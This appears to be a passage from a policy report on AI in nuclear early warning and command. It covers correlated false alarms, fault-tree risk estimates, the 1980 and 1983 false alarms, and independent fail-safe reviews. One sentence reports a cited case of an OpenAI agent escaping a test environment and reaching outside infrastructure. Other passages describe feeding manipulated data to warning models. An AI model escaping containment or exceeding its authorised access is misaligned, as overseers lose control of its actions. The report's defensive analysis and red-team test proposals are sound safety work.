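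An AI model could therefore improve each sensor and still make the pair less trustworthy. Suppose it cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, but causes the second sensor to give a false alarm one time in ten when the first does. A single alarm now means a 1% chance of attack instead of 0.1%, but agreement between the two means only a 9% chance instead of 50%, and joint false alarms come ten times as often. A procurement office that tested the feeds one at a time would record a success and miss the problem. It would have to test them together, and keeping one feed out of the model might be better still.

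The assumed daily chance of attack also matters a great deal. If officials in a crisis put it at one in a thousand, a single alarm implies about a 50% chance of attack, and two alarms whose errors coincide one time in ten imply about 91%. Officials base their starting estimate on intelligence and political judgement, which AI may also influence. According to the analyst Bruce Blair, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, once in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. If intelligence already pointed to an attack during a severe crisis, one faulty sensor could have been enough to justify that assessment.

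### The alarms of 1980 and 1983

On 28 May 1980, a warning display at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, a display at another command centre showed 9,000. The figures come from a declassified memo, apparently by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, that the National Security Archive has published. On 3 June, similar false data led officers to convene a threat assessment conference. Three days later, the computers produced almost the same data again, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

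A military briefing in the National Security Archive collection attributes the fault to a bad chip in transmission equipment and notes that NORAD had the same computer configuration in all three events. The sensors had worked correctly. The fault lay between them and the people reading the displays, so a second sensor whose data took the same route would have given no protection. The bottom row of the table covers this case.

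The errors were at least easy to doubt. According to the briefing, different centres showed different numbers at different times, and large missile counts appeared suddenly. After 6 June the military made a backup computer its primary system, and Strategic Air Command was to wait for NORAD's confidence assessment, or for data directly from the sensors, before readying its forces. A failing AI model may not leave such clues. It could send the same believable number to every centre, and Bianco and Paul warn that AI systems can produce incorrect outputs with high confidence.

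Brown's memo also raises the opposite danger, that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. A tool that reduced false alarms without adding shared faults would help reduce this danger.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from a single source, a satellite system that eventually reported five US missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Under the invented figures, one unconfirmed alarm on an ordinary day implies a 0.1% chance of attack, which supports his decision. But this was not an ordinary period, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. If the estimated chance of attack before the alarm had been one in a thousand, the same alarm would have implied a chance of about 50%.

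Petrov later explained that he doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Software trained only on sensor data would have lacked the knowledge of strategy behind that judgment. His argument would be weaker today because planners now take limited nuclear strikes seriously, and such a strike might involve only five missiles. Training a warning model to dismiss small attacks would reduce false alarms but make the model more likely to miss a real limited strike.

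### Estimating the chance of inadvertent war

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a US or Russian launch in response to a false warning. They based it on the three-stage American procedure and assumed the Russian one is roughly equivalent. A signal from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second system corroborates it, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president.

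In the main branch of the tree, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm at the threat assessment stage, its promotion to an attack conference, and a leader's decision to launch. A second route opens in a crisis, when officers might treat a signal from one sensor as serious if nobody explains it in time. A third is a nuclear terrorist attack that one state mistakes for the other's missiles.

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as independent events that occur at random at a constant average rate. They multiply the yearly rate of each type of alarm by the probabilities of the further failures needed to cause a mistaken launch, then add the results to get the total rate of mistaken launches. If that rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). If an alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve on average, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*).

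That last formula shows how AI could help by explaining alarms faster. If officers need two minutes on average to explain an alarm and have four minutes before a leader must decide, about 14% of alarms will still be unexplained at the deadline. If software cut the average to one minute, the share would fall to about 2%, so the state would be safer even if the software also doubled the number of alarms. This holds only if the faster explanations are correct, since software that wrongly confirms a false alarm makes things worse.

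The inputs are a mixture of records and judgement:

- The most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis is 2% a year, which corresponds to one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. The range runs from 0 to 6%, and a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.
- American records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and either none or two threat assessment conferences.
- Estimates of nuclear terrorism come from a survey of security experts.
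- No leader has ever launched on a false warning, so the probability of a launch comes from a statistical formula that begins by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

The last input rests on very little evidence. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false warning that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Under their starting assumption, one case without a launch would give an average estimate of one in three for the chance of a launch. That figure reflects how little anyone knows and may have almost nothing to do with how presidents behave.

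The conference records also point to the risk of correlated failure. There were 999 display conferences and six threat assessment conferences in seven years, and the 1980 computer fault caused at least one of the six.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different input values, under two assumptions about when leaders might believe a false warning.

| Leaders might launch on a false warning | Median chance per year | Mean chance per year | 90% range |
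|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a US-Russian crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in one case and 5,000 times in the other. History doesn't narrow either range much because, by the study's own check, 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting only a model whose best estimate exceeded about 8% a year.

The comparisons between policies are more useful. If one country kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. If both did, it would fall to 0.3%. Moving the submarines away gives the other country more time to check a warning, but this works only if that country believes they have moved, so the measure is not strictly unilateral. If one country kept its forces at lowered alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk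 would fall by about a quarter.

Barrett and colleagues did not include AI in the tree. AI would change at least four of the inputs: the number of alarms, the time needed to resolve them, the chance that officers promote a false one, and the chance that a leader believes it. It would also further weaken the assumption that alarms are independent, which the three false warnings in ten days in 1980 had already violated. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later covered nuclear war in general, but a broader model needs even more inputs of this kind.

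*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies review requested by Congress, concluded that there is too little direct evidence to estimate the probability of nuclear war empirically, and that the policy relevance of an overall figure was unclear. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector works, and found that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* is more sceptical, noting that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would have a net positive or negative effect. A government can reasonably use a fault tree to examine whether a shared AI model makes joint false alarms more common, but it should put very little trust in a result of 1% rather than 2% a year.

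### Deliberate deception by a third party

False alarms in these calculations happen by chance, but a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could cause one deliberately. Strategists call a war started this way a catalytic war, and the National Academies committee lists it among seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that nuclear terrorism would produce a mistaken warning serious enough to reach a leader at a median rate of 0.06% a year, compared with 1% for ordinary false alarms. But they assume that terrorists do not time an attack for a US-Russian crisis, and they acknowledge this may be wrong. Someone trying to start a war would probably wait for a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe a warning.

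An attacker might be able to cause a false warning without having a nuclear weapon or even convincingly simulating one in flight. Bianco and Paul describe how an attacker could feed manipulated data to an AI system and so mislead the people who rely on it. Disabling a sensor might also work. Blair, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, reported that NORAD worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained outage. It took this threat seriously enough to treat an outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under that rule, a hacker could produce a warning during a crisis just by causing an outage.

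Deception also limits what better sensors can achieve. If a successful deception of both feeds is as likely on a given day as a real attack, then when both feeds report an attack, the chance that it is real is at most 50%, even if the sensors make no errors. If an AI model merges the feeds, the deceiver has to fool only one system instead of two.

A state can test much of its warning systems' vulnerability to deception without knowing who would deceive them. Its own testers can try to corrupt two warning feeds from a single point, or take a sensor offline during a drill and see how officers and software handle the missing data. Identifying the culprit is harder, because investigators may need days to trace an intrusion and a leader may have only minutes to decide. The state can at least decide in advance not to treat an outage alone as evidence of attack, although this risks a late reaction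 if an attacker has blinded the sensor.

### Net assessment

Self-assessment and fault trees mostly cover one state's systems. Net assessment, a term from American defence planning, compares both sides' forces, sensors and command systems and works through how each side would react to the other. This matters for AI because the two sides' tools may interact badly even if each works as designed.

A state can test its AI tools thoroughly and still miss a risk that arises from a rival's response to one of them. Suppose state A uses AI to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. Its rival, B, learns of this and plans to move its launchers out of their garrisons earlier in a crisis so that they survive. A also has a warning model, which it trained in peacetime, when the launchers seldom moved. When B disperses its launchers, the model classifies the movement as preparation for a strike.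 A raises its alert level, and B takes that as confirmation of its fears. To look for such cases, A could fill in the Livermore grid of decisions and influences twice, once from its own position and once from B's.

Intelligence agencies can't assess these risks alone. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), American agencies do not, for long-standing oversight reasons, analyse how adversaries interact with US plans and choices, and they do not typically assess US vulnerabilities. An analyst may therefore know in detail what a rival's missile force is doing without being asked whether an American programme caused it.

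US Strategic Command has something closer to a net assessment. It assesses the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary and updates the assessment daily. The commander sends a weekly summary to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the assessment went directly to the president at least twice early in the Russia-Ukraine crisis. Analysts watch how an adversary responds when the United States begins an exercise, makes a statement or alerts its forces. But the National Academies committee found that the assessment's scope excluded AI, cyber operations, space, and inadvertent or accidental launch. Other agencies either did not know about the capability or dismissed it. The United States could widen the assessment's scope without consulting other countries.

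Even a broad net assessment would rest on guesses about B's software, which B has strong reasons to hide. The 2024 committee criticised officials for habitually planning around the worst case or the most likely one, and recommended a wider range of scenarios. In the example, A needs only to recognise that early dispersal is a plausible response and test how its own model would assess it, which A can do without knowing how B's system works.

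### Scarce data and the limits of testing

No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers cannot train a warning model on data from one. They have to use missile tests, space launches, simulations and past false alarms. They can measure how well a model recognises a simulated attack, but nobody could confirm the 99% detection rate in the calculation above for a real one. Outside analysts have even less data, because NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

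Waiting for errors to appear is not a practical way to prove that they are rare. Testers would need about 3,000 days, or roughly eight years, without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a system gives one on fewer than one day in a thousand. They would need about 8,200 years without a joint false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that these occur on fewer than one day in a million.

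The correlation between two feeds is easier to test. Each false alarm from one sensor lets testers check whether the other would have erred too, and about 300 such alarms without a joint error would show that the second sensor errs less than 1% of the time when the first does. At the American rates of 1977 to 1983, a warning centre would collect that many single-sensor alarms in one to seven years. A government that has kept its old recordings could run them through a new model before installing it. It could also corrupt one feed and check whether the model's reading of the other changes. These tests would reveal many shared faults, but they can't show how the model would behave in a war that destroys satellites, fills the sky with decoys and produces data unlike anything in the recordings.

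Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets a specification, works only for properties they can specify. They might prove that a model cannot send a message to the missile crews, or that a small change in one input will not turn a low probability of attack into a high one. But even with better proof techniques, they could not prove that the model will recognise an attack, because nobody can write a complete specification of what every attack looks like.

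The ELN framework includes a pledge to keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". That standard is harder to meet for some tasks than for others. Engineers can thoroughly check software that matches the timestamps of satellite and radar data, because every test has a known right answer. But when software estimates whether a rival is about to attack, years can pass without anyone learning whether its estimates were accurate.

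## Independent reviews of nuclear weapons and command systems

Officials who test a warning system have often bought it or run it, so they may overlook its faults or hesitate to report them. A fail-safe review gives the task to outsiders. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes such reviews as periodic and comprehensive. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), calls for them to cover accidents, unauthorised acts and mistaken use, including a launch in response to a false warning. Covering mistaken use matters because AI is more likely to affect warnings than the locks on weapons.

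The safeguards include coded locks that a crew must open before it can fire, switches that prevent a detonation if other safety steps fail, and the rule that nobody can launch alone. A state can have all of these and still be in danger because people ignore them. In August 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with nuclear warheads instead of inert ones on six cruise missiles. *Nuclear Fail-Safe* (Zhu, 2024) recounts that the bomber had stood for about nine hours without a special guard before anyone discovered the warheads. Investigators blamed failures of training, discipline, supervision and leadership. Zhu, who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, concludes from such cases that states need regular reviews to make sure people follow the safeguards.

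Armed forces already inspect their own nuclear systems. *Title 10, Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code requires the commander of STRATCOM, the head of the Navy's missile programme and two Air Force commanders to assess the safety, security and reliability of their systems in every even-numbered year. A fail-safe review instead relies on experts and former officials who take no part in daily operations. It also covers the whole nuclear enterprise, including the boundaries between organisations' responsibilities.

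A posture review also differs from a fail-safe review, because it decides what nuclear forces are for. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises a New Delhi workshop where American participants said that a fail-safe review is independent of doctrine. Whatever its strategy, a state has to protect the supply chain for its weapon components and keep its communications secure.

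A review could also cover doctrine. Participants at an earlier meeting in Beijing listed no-first-use policies and measures to give leaders more time to decide among the possible subjects, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Reviewers who exclude doctrine can find a faulty chip in a warning computer, but they can't ask whether a leader should have to decide within minutes of that computer's warning, which may be the more important question for preventing mistaken use.

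### From bombers to missiles

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum by the US Air Force's chief of staff that contains one of the earliest known uses of "fail-safe" in nuclear operations. The Air Force wanted to be able to launch its alert bombers without committing them to an attack, so crews would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction. If a radio broke, a headquarters was destroyed or the president had not made up his mind, the bombers would therefore not attack. The disadvantage was that they would also fail to attack if a valid order did not reach them.

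A ballistic missile cannot turn back after launch, so a state must either prevent a wrong launch or find a way to destroy the missile in flight. The first American fail-safe review studied both.

### The Kirkpatrick committee

In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up an independent advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Berghofer writes that Congress mandated the review, but NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* credits Cheney, who had the strong support of Senator Sam Nunn, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Nunn later co-founded NTI, which is both the main source of public information about fail-safe reviews and their main advocate.

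Cheney asked the committee whether the command system met both halves of the always/never requirement. He also asked whether it was desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and post-launch destruct devices on all American nuclear weapons. Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction, and five study groups contributed to the review. To protect their independence, the members and their staff heard from authorities outside government, considered dissenting views on the study groups' results, and used red teams, which attack a system or argument to find weaknesses. These details come from NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*, which relies on a heavily redacted version of the report.

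The committee's recommendation with the clearest result was to put coded locks on submarines' ballistic missiles. A crew with a valid launch order would also need the code, and the Pentagon accepted the risk that the code might not reach them. The Pentagon's plans for the locks appear in the 1994 posture review and in a 1995 statement to Congress, and NTI concludes from secondary sources that the Navy finished installing them in 1996 or 1997.

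Much less is public about the destruct devices. The study group considered them for land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, short-range attack missiles and bombs, and identified five options: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. Presumably, an "active destruct" device would destroy a missile on command, while an "active enable" device would destroy it unless it received a command to continue, much as the 1958 bombers would have turned back without such a command. One danger is that an enemy who stole the codes or jammed the signal could defeat a whole retaliatory strike. The public record doesn't show what the committee finally recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

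Some of the published recommendations would have needed partners, including multilateral crisis communications and joint initiatives with Russia to provide timely launch warning, but the United States could improve reliability standards for personnel on its own. According to at least one public statement, the Pentagon also took steps to clarify the procedures for emergency messages to the forces. An internal Pentagon paper contained at least four of the committee's risk reduction measures, but it dates from November 1991, while the committee was still at work, so NTI cannot tell which influenced the other. The submarine locks are therefore the only change that outsiders can trace to the committee with much confidence.

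### Section 1644 and the second review

Nunn proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states conduct fail-safe reviews. Congress ordered a new American review in section 1644 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, which became law in December 2021. The section is headed "Review of Safety, Security, and Reliability of Nuclear Weapons and Related Systems". Congress found that new threats had arisen since the first review "in the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" (quoted in Berghofer). It told the secretary of defense to provide for an independent review, "conducted in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's.

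The finding does not list AI among the new threats, but NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that the reviewers did examine it. In its October 2022 posture review, the Biden administration also promised that the reviewers would cover the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, as well as the weapons and NC3, so their remit included the likely sources of a mistaken launch.

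Berghofer describes the reviewers as semi-independent people from outside the nuclear enterprise who had access to classified information. They probably finished in the last weeks of 2024. Participants at meetings in Beijing and London that October described the review as nearly complete, and Berghofer says the reviewers finished it shortly before President Trump took office.

Accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed on the results. NTI states on an undated page that the review was "concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", and repeats the claim of a briefing on its overview page, which lists activity from 2026. In October 2025, however, Berghofer wrote that one could assume Congress had not yet received a briefing. A briefing probably did take place, because NTI worked with Congress on the mandate and states the briefing as a fact, while Berghofer offers only an assumption.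 NTI does not give a date for the briefing or say which members attended.

There is even less evidence about what the government did next. Berghofer noted that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or its plans for the findings. The workplan in NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) includes efforts to encourage Washington to implement the findings, which suggests that much remained to be done in October 2025. As of May 2026, both the findings and their implementation were still classified.

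The Biden administration chose not to release even a redacted version, reasoning that publication might discourage other states from conducting reviews by creating an expectation that they publish theirs too. American and Pakistani participants in the May 2026 workshop saw the secrecy as a missed opportunity, because a government considering its first review has no recent example to study.

### Oversight in France and Britain

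France has a permanent system, the *contrôle gouvernemental*, set out in its defence code. One chain of command carries out the nuclear mission and a separate chain is responsible for security. A special gendarmerie unit, which does not answer to the chief of staff, conducts some of the reviews. Staff also report problems too minor to count as incidents, in case several combine into something worse.

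France updates its rules as threats change. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the president revised them by decree in February 2024 because critical information systems were becoming more vulnerable, and a decree of April 2025 tightened control over subcontractors. Both changes are relevant to AI, which depends on such systems and often comes from outside suppliers. French officials saw no immediate need for an independent review. France's separate security chain protects inspectors from pressure by the commanders they inspect, but it does not include people from outside the system.

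Britain relies on an in-house body, the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group, to audit its deterrent for vulnerabilities. Rear Admiral John Gower, who oversaw the deterrent at the Ministry of Defence, was responsible for the annual vulnerability report from 2008 to 2014. He later called the group's work comprehensive and independent of policy, but also wrote that the group "worked for me". NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) calls the process semi-independent, which seems about right.

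British officials told the delegation that they opposed an American-style review and thought it might be redundant. They conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers". They also pointed out that the United States independently reviews Britain's arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. This annual review is an outside check, but it depends on another government and so is not strictly unilateral.

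Another of their arguments has weakened since October 2024. They said then that Britain had only one nuclear weapon system, while the American arsenal was large and varied. The British government announced in its 2025 defence review that it would bring back an air-launched component, which will give the assessment group new aircraft, weapons and procedures to examine, and new connections between them.

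France and Britain differ most in what they tell their legislators. Members of the French parliament can question the minister and the military chief in charge, and French officials were surprised to learn that this isn't common elsewhere. British ministers cannot say anything about the review mechanisms, even to Parliament.

### The reception in Asia

Since 2024 NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The published summaries show what participants were willing to agree on, which may differ from their governments' views. The organisers also campaign for reviews, so the summaries tend to present them favourably.

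Participants in Beijing had trouble with the term "fail-safe", which does not translate easily into Chinese. Suggested translations ranged from preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons to managing the consequences of an accident. A ministry that adopted the second meaning might prepare well for a warhead fire without ever examining its warning software. Chinese participants wanted a definition in military language, which they thought political and military leaders would find clearer.

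Zhu favours regular internal reviews and writes that China would welcome an account of the American experience. He thinks China's no-first-use pledge and its reported practice of storing warheads separately from missiles lower the risk of a blunder. According to NTI, an American delegation that included a former head of STRATCOM met Chinese foreign ministry representatives in October 2025. This suggests official interest, but China has not publicly committed to a review.

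Indian participants made a similar argument about posture. They accepted the value of independent audits but said India's no-first-use doctrine, low alert status and separately stored warheads make unauthorised use less likely than in a force on high alert. They therefore thought India might need different kinds of review at different intervals.

A relaxed posture reduces some risks, but it isn't evidence that equipment and crews work as intended. In March 2022 a supersonic missile from India landed in Pakistan. Sultan (2025) recounts in *Nuclear 'Fail-Safe' Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia* that India blamed the launch on a technical malfunction, while several senior Pakistani officials believed that India was testing Pakistan's defences. If India's explanation is right, this was the kind of failure that reviewers look for.

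Pakistani participants were more doubtful that one state's review is enough. They argued in March 2025 that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe steps credible, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). This argument is strong if the aim is to reassure India, but much weaker if the aim is to find faults in Pakistan's own systems. At the second workshop, in May 2026, participants noted that different Pakistani institutions manage different nuclear risks, and that only a few people see all of them from day to day. A review could help with this problem without India's participation.

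The campaign has also sought collective support. In February 2026 five organisations issued *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement with 75 signatories, according to APLN's *Group Statement* (2026). NTI and its partners asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to jointly endorse fail-safe measures around the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that spring. Alvira's *Memo from New York* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without agreeing on a substantive outcome document. A joint endorsement might have encouraged hesitant governments, but they can begin a review without one.

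### What a review should test now

On 16 July 2026 a gathering of Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for fail-safe reviews to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". That wording fits an attack better than an accident, such as a state's own warning model misreading sensor data without any manipulation or loss of control.

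ELN's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a broader test of whether existing safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use still work once AI is present. Reviewers would check whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is still clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. The commentary also cites the recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. It uses the case to argue for barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role, but does not treat it as evidence that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

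Participants in the 2026 Pakistan workshop added human-machine interaction and the possibility that several small problems might trigger one another. The American participants in New Delhi had stressed supply chains. A review team could design practical tests for these concerns, going beyond the written questions of a self-assessment.

| What to test | How a review team might do it |
|---|---|
| Limits on access | Let a red team use the AI tool's own permissions and see which other systems it can reach |
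| Corrupted data or outputs | Alter a sensor feed, or the tool's report on its way to an officer, and record who notices |
| Interruption | Switch the tool off in the middle of a drill and time how long staff need to work without it |
| Responsibility | Ask each organisation separately who must act if the tool is wrong, then compare the answers |
| Supply chain | Try to slip an unapproved change into a contractor's software update |
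| Interaction | Combine a cyberattack, a lost sensor and a misleading AI assessment in one crisis scenario |

A review can add most to ordinary inspections by testing how systems interact. Suppose a communications command installs software that finds the fastest route for orders, and its inspectors correctly report that orders now arrive sooner. The warning centre's inspectors, who tested their equipment before the update, also correctly report no fault. But warning data use some of the same links, and in a crisis the software delays the data to make room for orders, so the president gets the warning late.

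Reviewers also need a rule for deciding what counts as safe. The Drell panel on warhead safety, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, offered a useful one in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel argued that in any dispute someone should have to prove the system safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough. Under that rule, an AI tool with a short, clean record would not pass on that record alone.

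The panel could refer to numerical standards. Since 1968, American officials have required that the chance of a warhead detonating prematurely through a component fault be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would have states set a comparable limit for command systems, in the form of a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch.

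Such a limit would be much harder to apply to software that interprets warnings. Engineers can't confirm that warheads meet the limit by waiting for failures, just as they couldn't with rare false alarms, so they rely heavily on the warhead's design. In a modern American warhead, two "strong links" have to close before it can arm. One responds to a coded input and the other to motion that matches the weapon's flight. A "weak link" breaks in a fire and stops the weapon from arming. Engineers understand how each part fails and can analyse the combinations, but they have no comparable account of every way a large neural network might misinterpret sensor data.

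Reviewers could still apply the standard to the barriers around the model. If a physical one-way link lets the model receive sensor data but gives it no path to the launch system, they can inspect the link without understanding the model. The link would not protect a leader from a convincing false warning, so reviewers would also have to examine how officers check the model's output.

Another difficulty is that about thirty years separated the two American reviews, while AI models can change within months. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested smaller, "modular" reviews between the comprehensive ones, each covering a single technology or programme. They said the AI part of the 2022–24 American review could be updated this way. A state that has never held a review could also start with one module. It should then widen the inquiry, since a review of the AI tool alone could miss the tool's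 effects on everything connected to it.

### Secrecy, independence and follow-up

Most of what reviewers find has to stay secret, so outsiders can't easily tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Pakistani participants asked how a state could show that it had finished a review if all the results remained classified. A state can become safer without proving this to anyone abroad, whether or not openness would reassure rivals. But its own citizens have reason to want some evidence that the government is repairing the faults reviewers found.

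A government can provide some evidence about a review without publishing all of it. The redacted Kirkpatrick report includes the committee's charter and topics of inquiry, and according to Berghofer, Congress received a classified briefing on the results. The Drell panel went further, stating openly that the warheads on the Navy's new Trident II missile lacked the explosive least likely to detonate in an accident and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. It kept its discussion of individual weapons for a classified section.

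That precedent applies only partly to AI. A foreign enemy can do little with the knowledge that a warhead might explode in a handling accident, but an enemy that learned how to fool a warning model might then be able to do it. A government could still publish the reviewers' names and terms of reference, and report each year how many of their recommendations it has accepted and carried out. A legislative committee with the right clearances could check those numbers.

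Reviewers may also depend on the people they review. The Drell panel found this problem in two existing American safety groups. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the group examining it, and most members usually reported to that service, which created career conflicts of interest. The panel proposed separate red teams for every weapon system, drawn jointly from the defense and energy departments. Nobody developing a weapon would be allowed to sit on the team that examined it. If a team could not settle a safety dispute with the designers, it could appeal to more senior officials and, if necessary, directly to the secretaries of defense and energy.

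US law now requires part of this. Each American weapons laboratory must have red teams that include experts from the other laboratories to challenge its annual warhead assessments, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*. But those teams report to the head of the laboratory whose work they challenge, which is a weaker arrangement than reporting directly to two cabinet secretaries.

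NTI's workshops produced a simpler rule, "no double-hatting", meaning that reviewers should not currently hold operational jobs in the nuclear force. The rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but retired officials may still defend systems they helped to build. Reviewers also need the cooperation of the people they question. American participants recommended promising staff that they would not suffer for disclosing a weakness and that whatever they disclosed would stay classified. Those promises probably make answers franker but reduce public accountability.

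AI makes it harder to find independent reviewers. The Drell panel noted that most nuclear weapons experts worked for a few laboratories and contractors, and that conflict-of-interest rules made it difficult to recruit them. A review of military AI faces this shortage in both nuclear operations and current AI models, since many people who understand the models work for companies that sell them. A government could use specialists from a supplier's competitors as red-teamers without giving them a vote on the conclusions. The United States already has its weapons laboratories check one another's work in a similar way.

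The most damaging objection to independent reviews is that governments may shelve the findings. By 1973 American experts had identified technical ways to make the stockpile safer, but a presidential task group found in 1985 that modifications had begun only in 1984. Another group warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. In 1990 the Drell panel complained that serious issues had gone unattended for at least ten years. The energy department's top post for nuclear weapons had been vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years.

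Repeated reviews can also produce results. The 1985 group recommended a joint council to oversee nuclear weapons, and the government created one. The 1988 group recommended a safety committee under that council, and the government had set it up by the autumn of 1989. When officials found a serious safety problem in nuclear artillery shells, they modified the shells quickly enough for the Drell panel to call the response exemplary. Officials seem more likely to act on findings when someone follows up, which is a reason to give each new team the previous team's recommendations and require it to report what the government did about them.

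The submarine locks were a success by these standards, though the Navy took four or five years after the Kirkpatrick report to install them. If the Pentagon takes as long to act on the AI recommendations of 2024, it will carry them out in 2028 or 2029, possibly on software it bought after the reviewers wrote them.

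## Rules for human control and decision time in nuclear planning

A government can also limit AI before it buys the software by writing the limits into its posture reviews, laws, procurement rules and war plans, none of which requires another country's agreement. A president can replace a posture review or change the guidance for war plans without Congress, but only Congress can repeal a law. Procurement rules may be the most practical for AI, because they apply while the military can still refuse a product.

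### Combinations of technologies in a posture review

Durkalec and colleagues propose posture reviews that would sort combinations of technologies by whether they add risk, reduce it or replace nuclear use. For example, autonomous data collection, AI decision support and resilient space communications might together reduce the pressure on a leader to act hastily, but this benefit would disappear if the leader trusted the advice too much and an adversary learned to exploit that trust. They suggest combining AI-enabled cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and long-range conventional missiles as a possible alternative to nuclear use. But they warn that if an attacker uses new technologies to blind an enemy and cut its communications, the enemy's leader could mistake a limited strike for an attempt to destroy the leadership.

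The tools that could replace a nuclear weapon are therefore nearly the same ones that could cause panic. Reviewers can deal with this by restricting targets, but not by listing approved and forbidden technologies. Suppose state A plans to disable B's air defences with a cyberattack on a communications hub, and A's reviewers discover that the hub also carries B's nuclear warning data. A can keep the cyber weapon but take that hub off the target list, or require the president's approval to attack it. A can do either without B's agreement or knowledge.

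The published review's findings will change war plans only if someone writes them into the classified guidance that officers use to build strike plans.

### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters most because it extends the promise to warnings and advice as well as orders. However, the administration did not publish a list of critical actions or define what the person in the loop has to do.

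Britain, France and the United States made almost the same promise, of "human control and involvement", in a working paper for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Any of them could have made it alone, and Britain had already promised a few weeks earlier to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI. The British wording would still allow a prime minister to rely on an AI assessment that nobody had checked.

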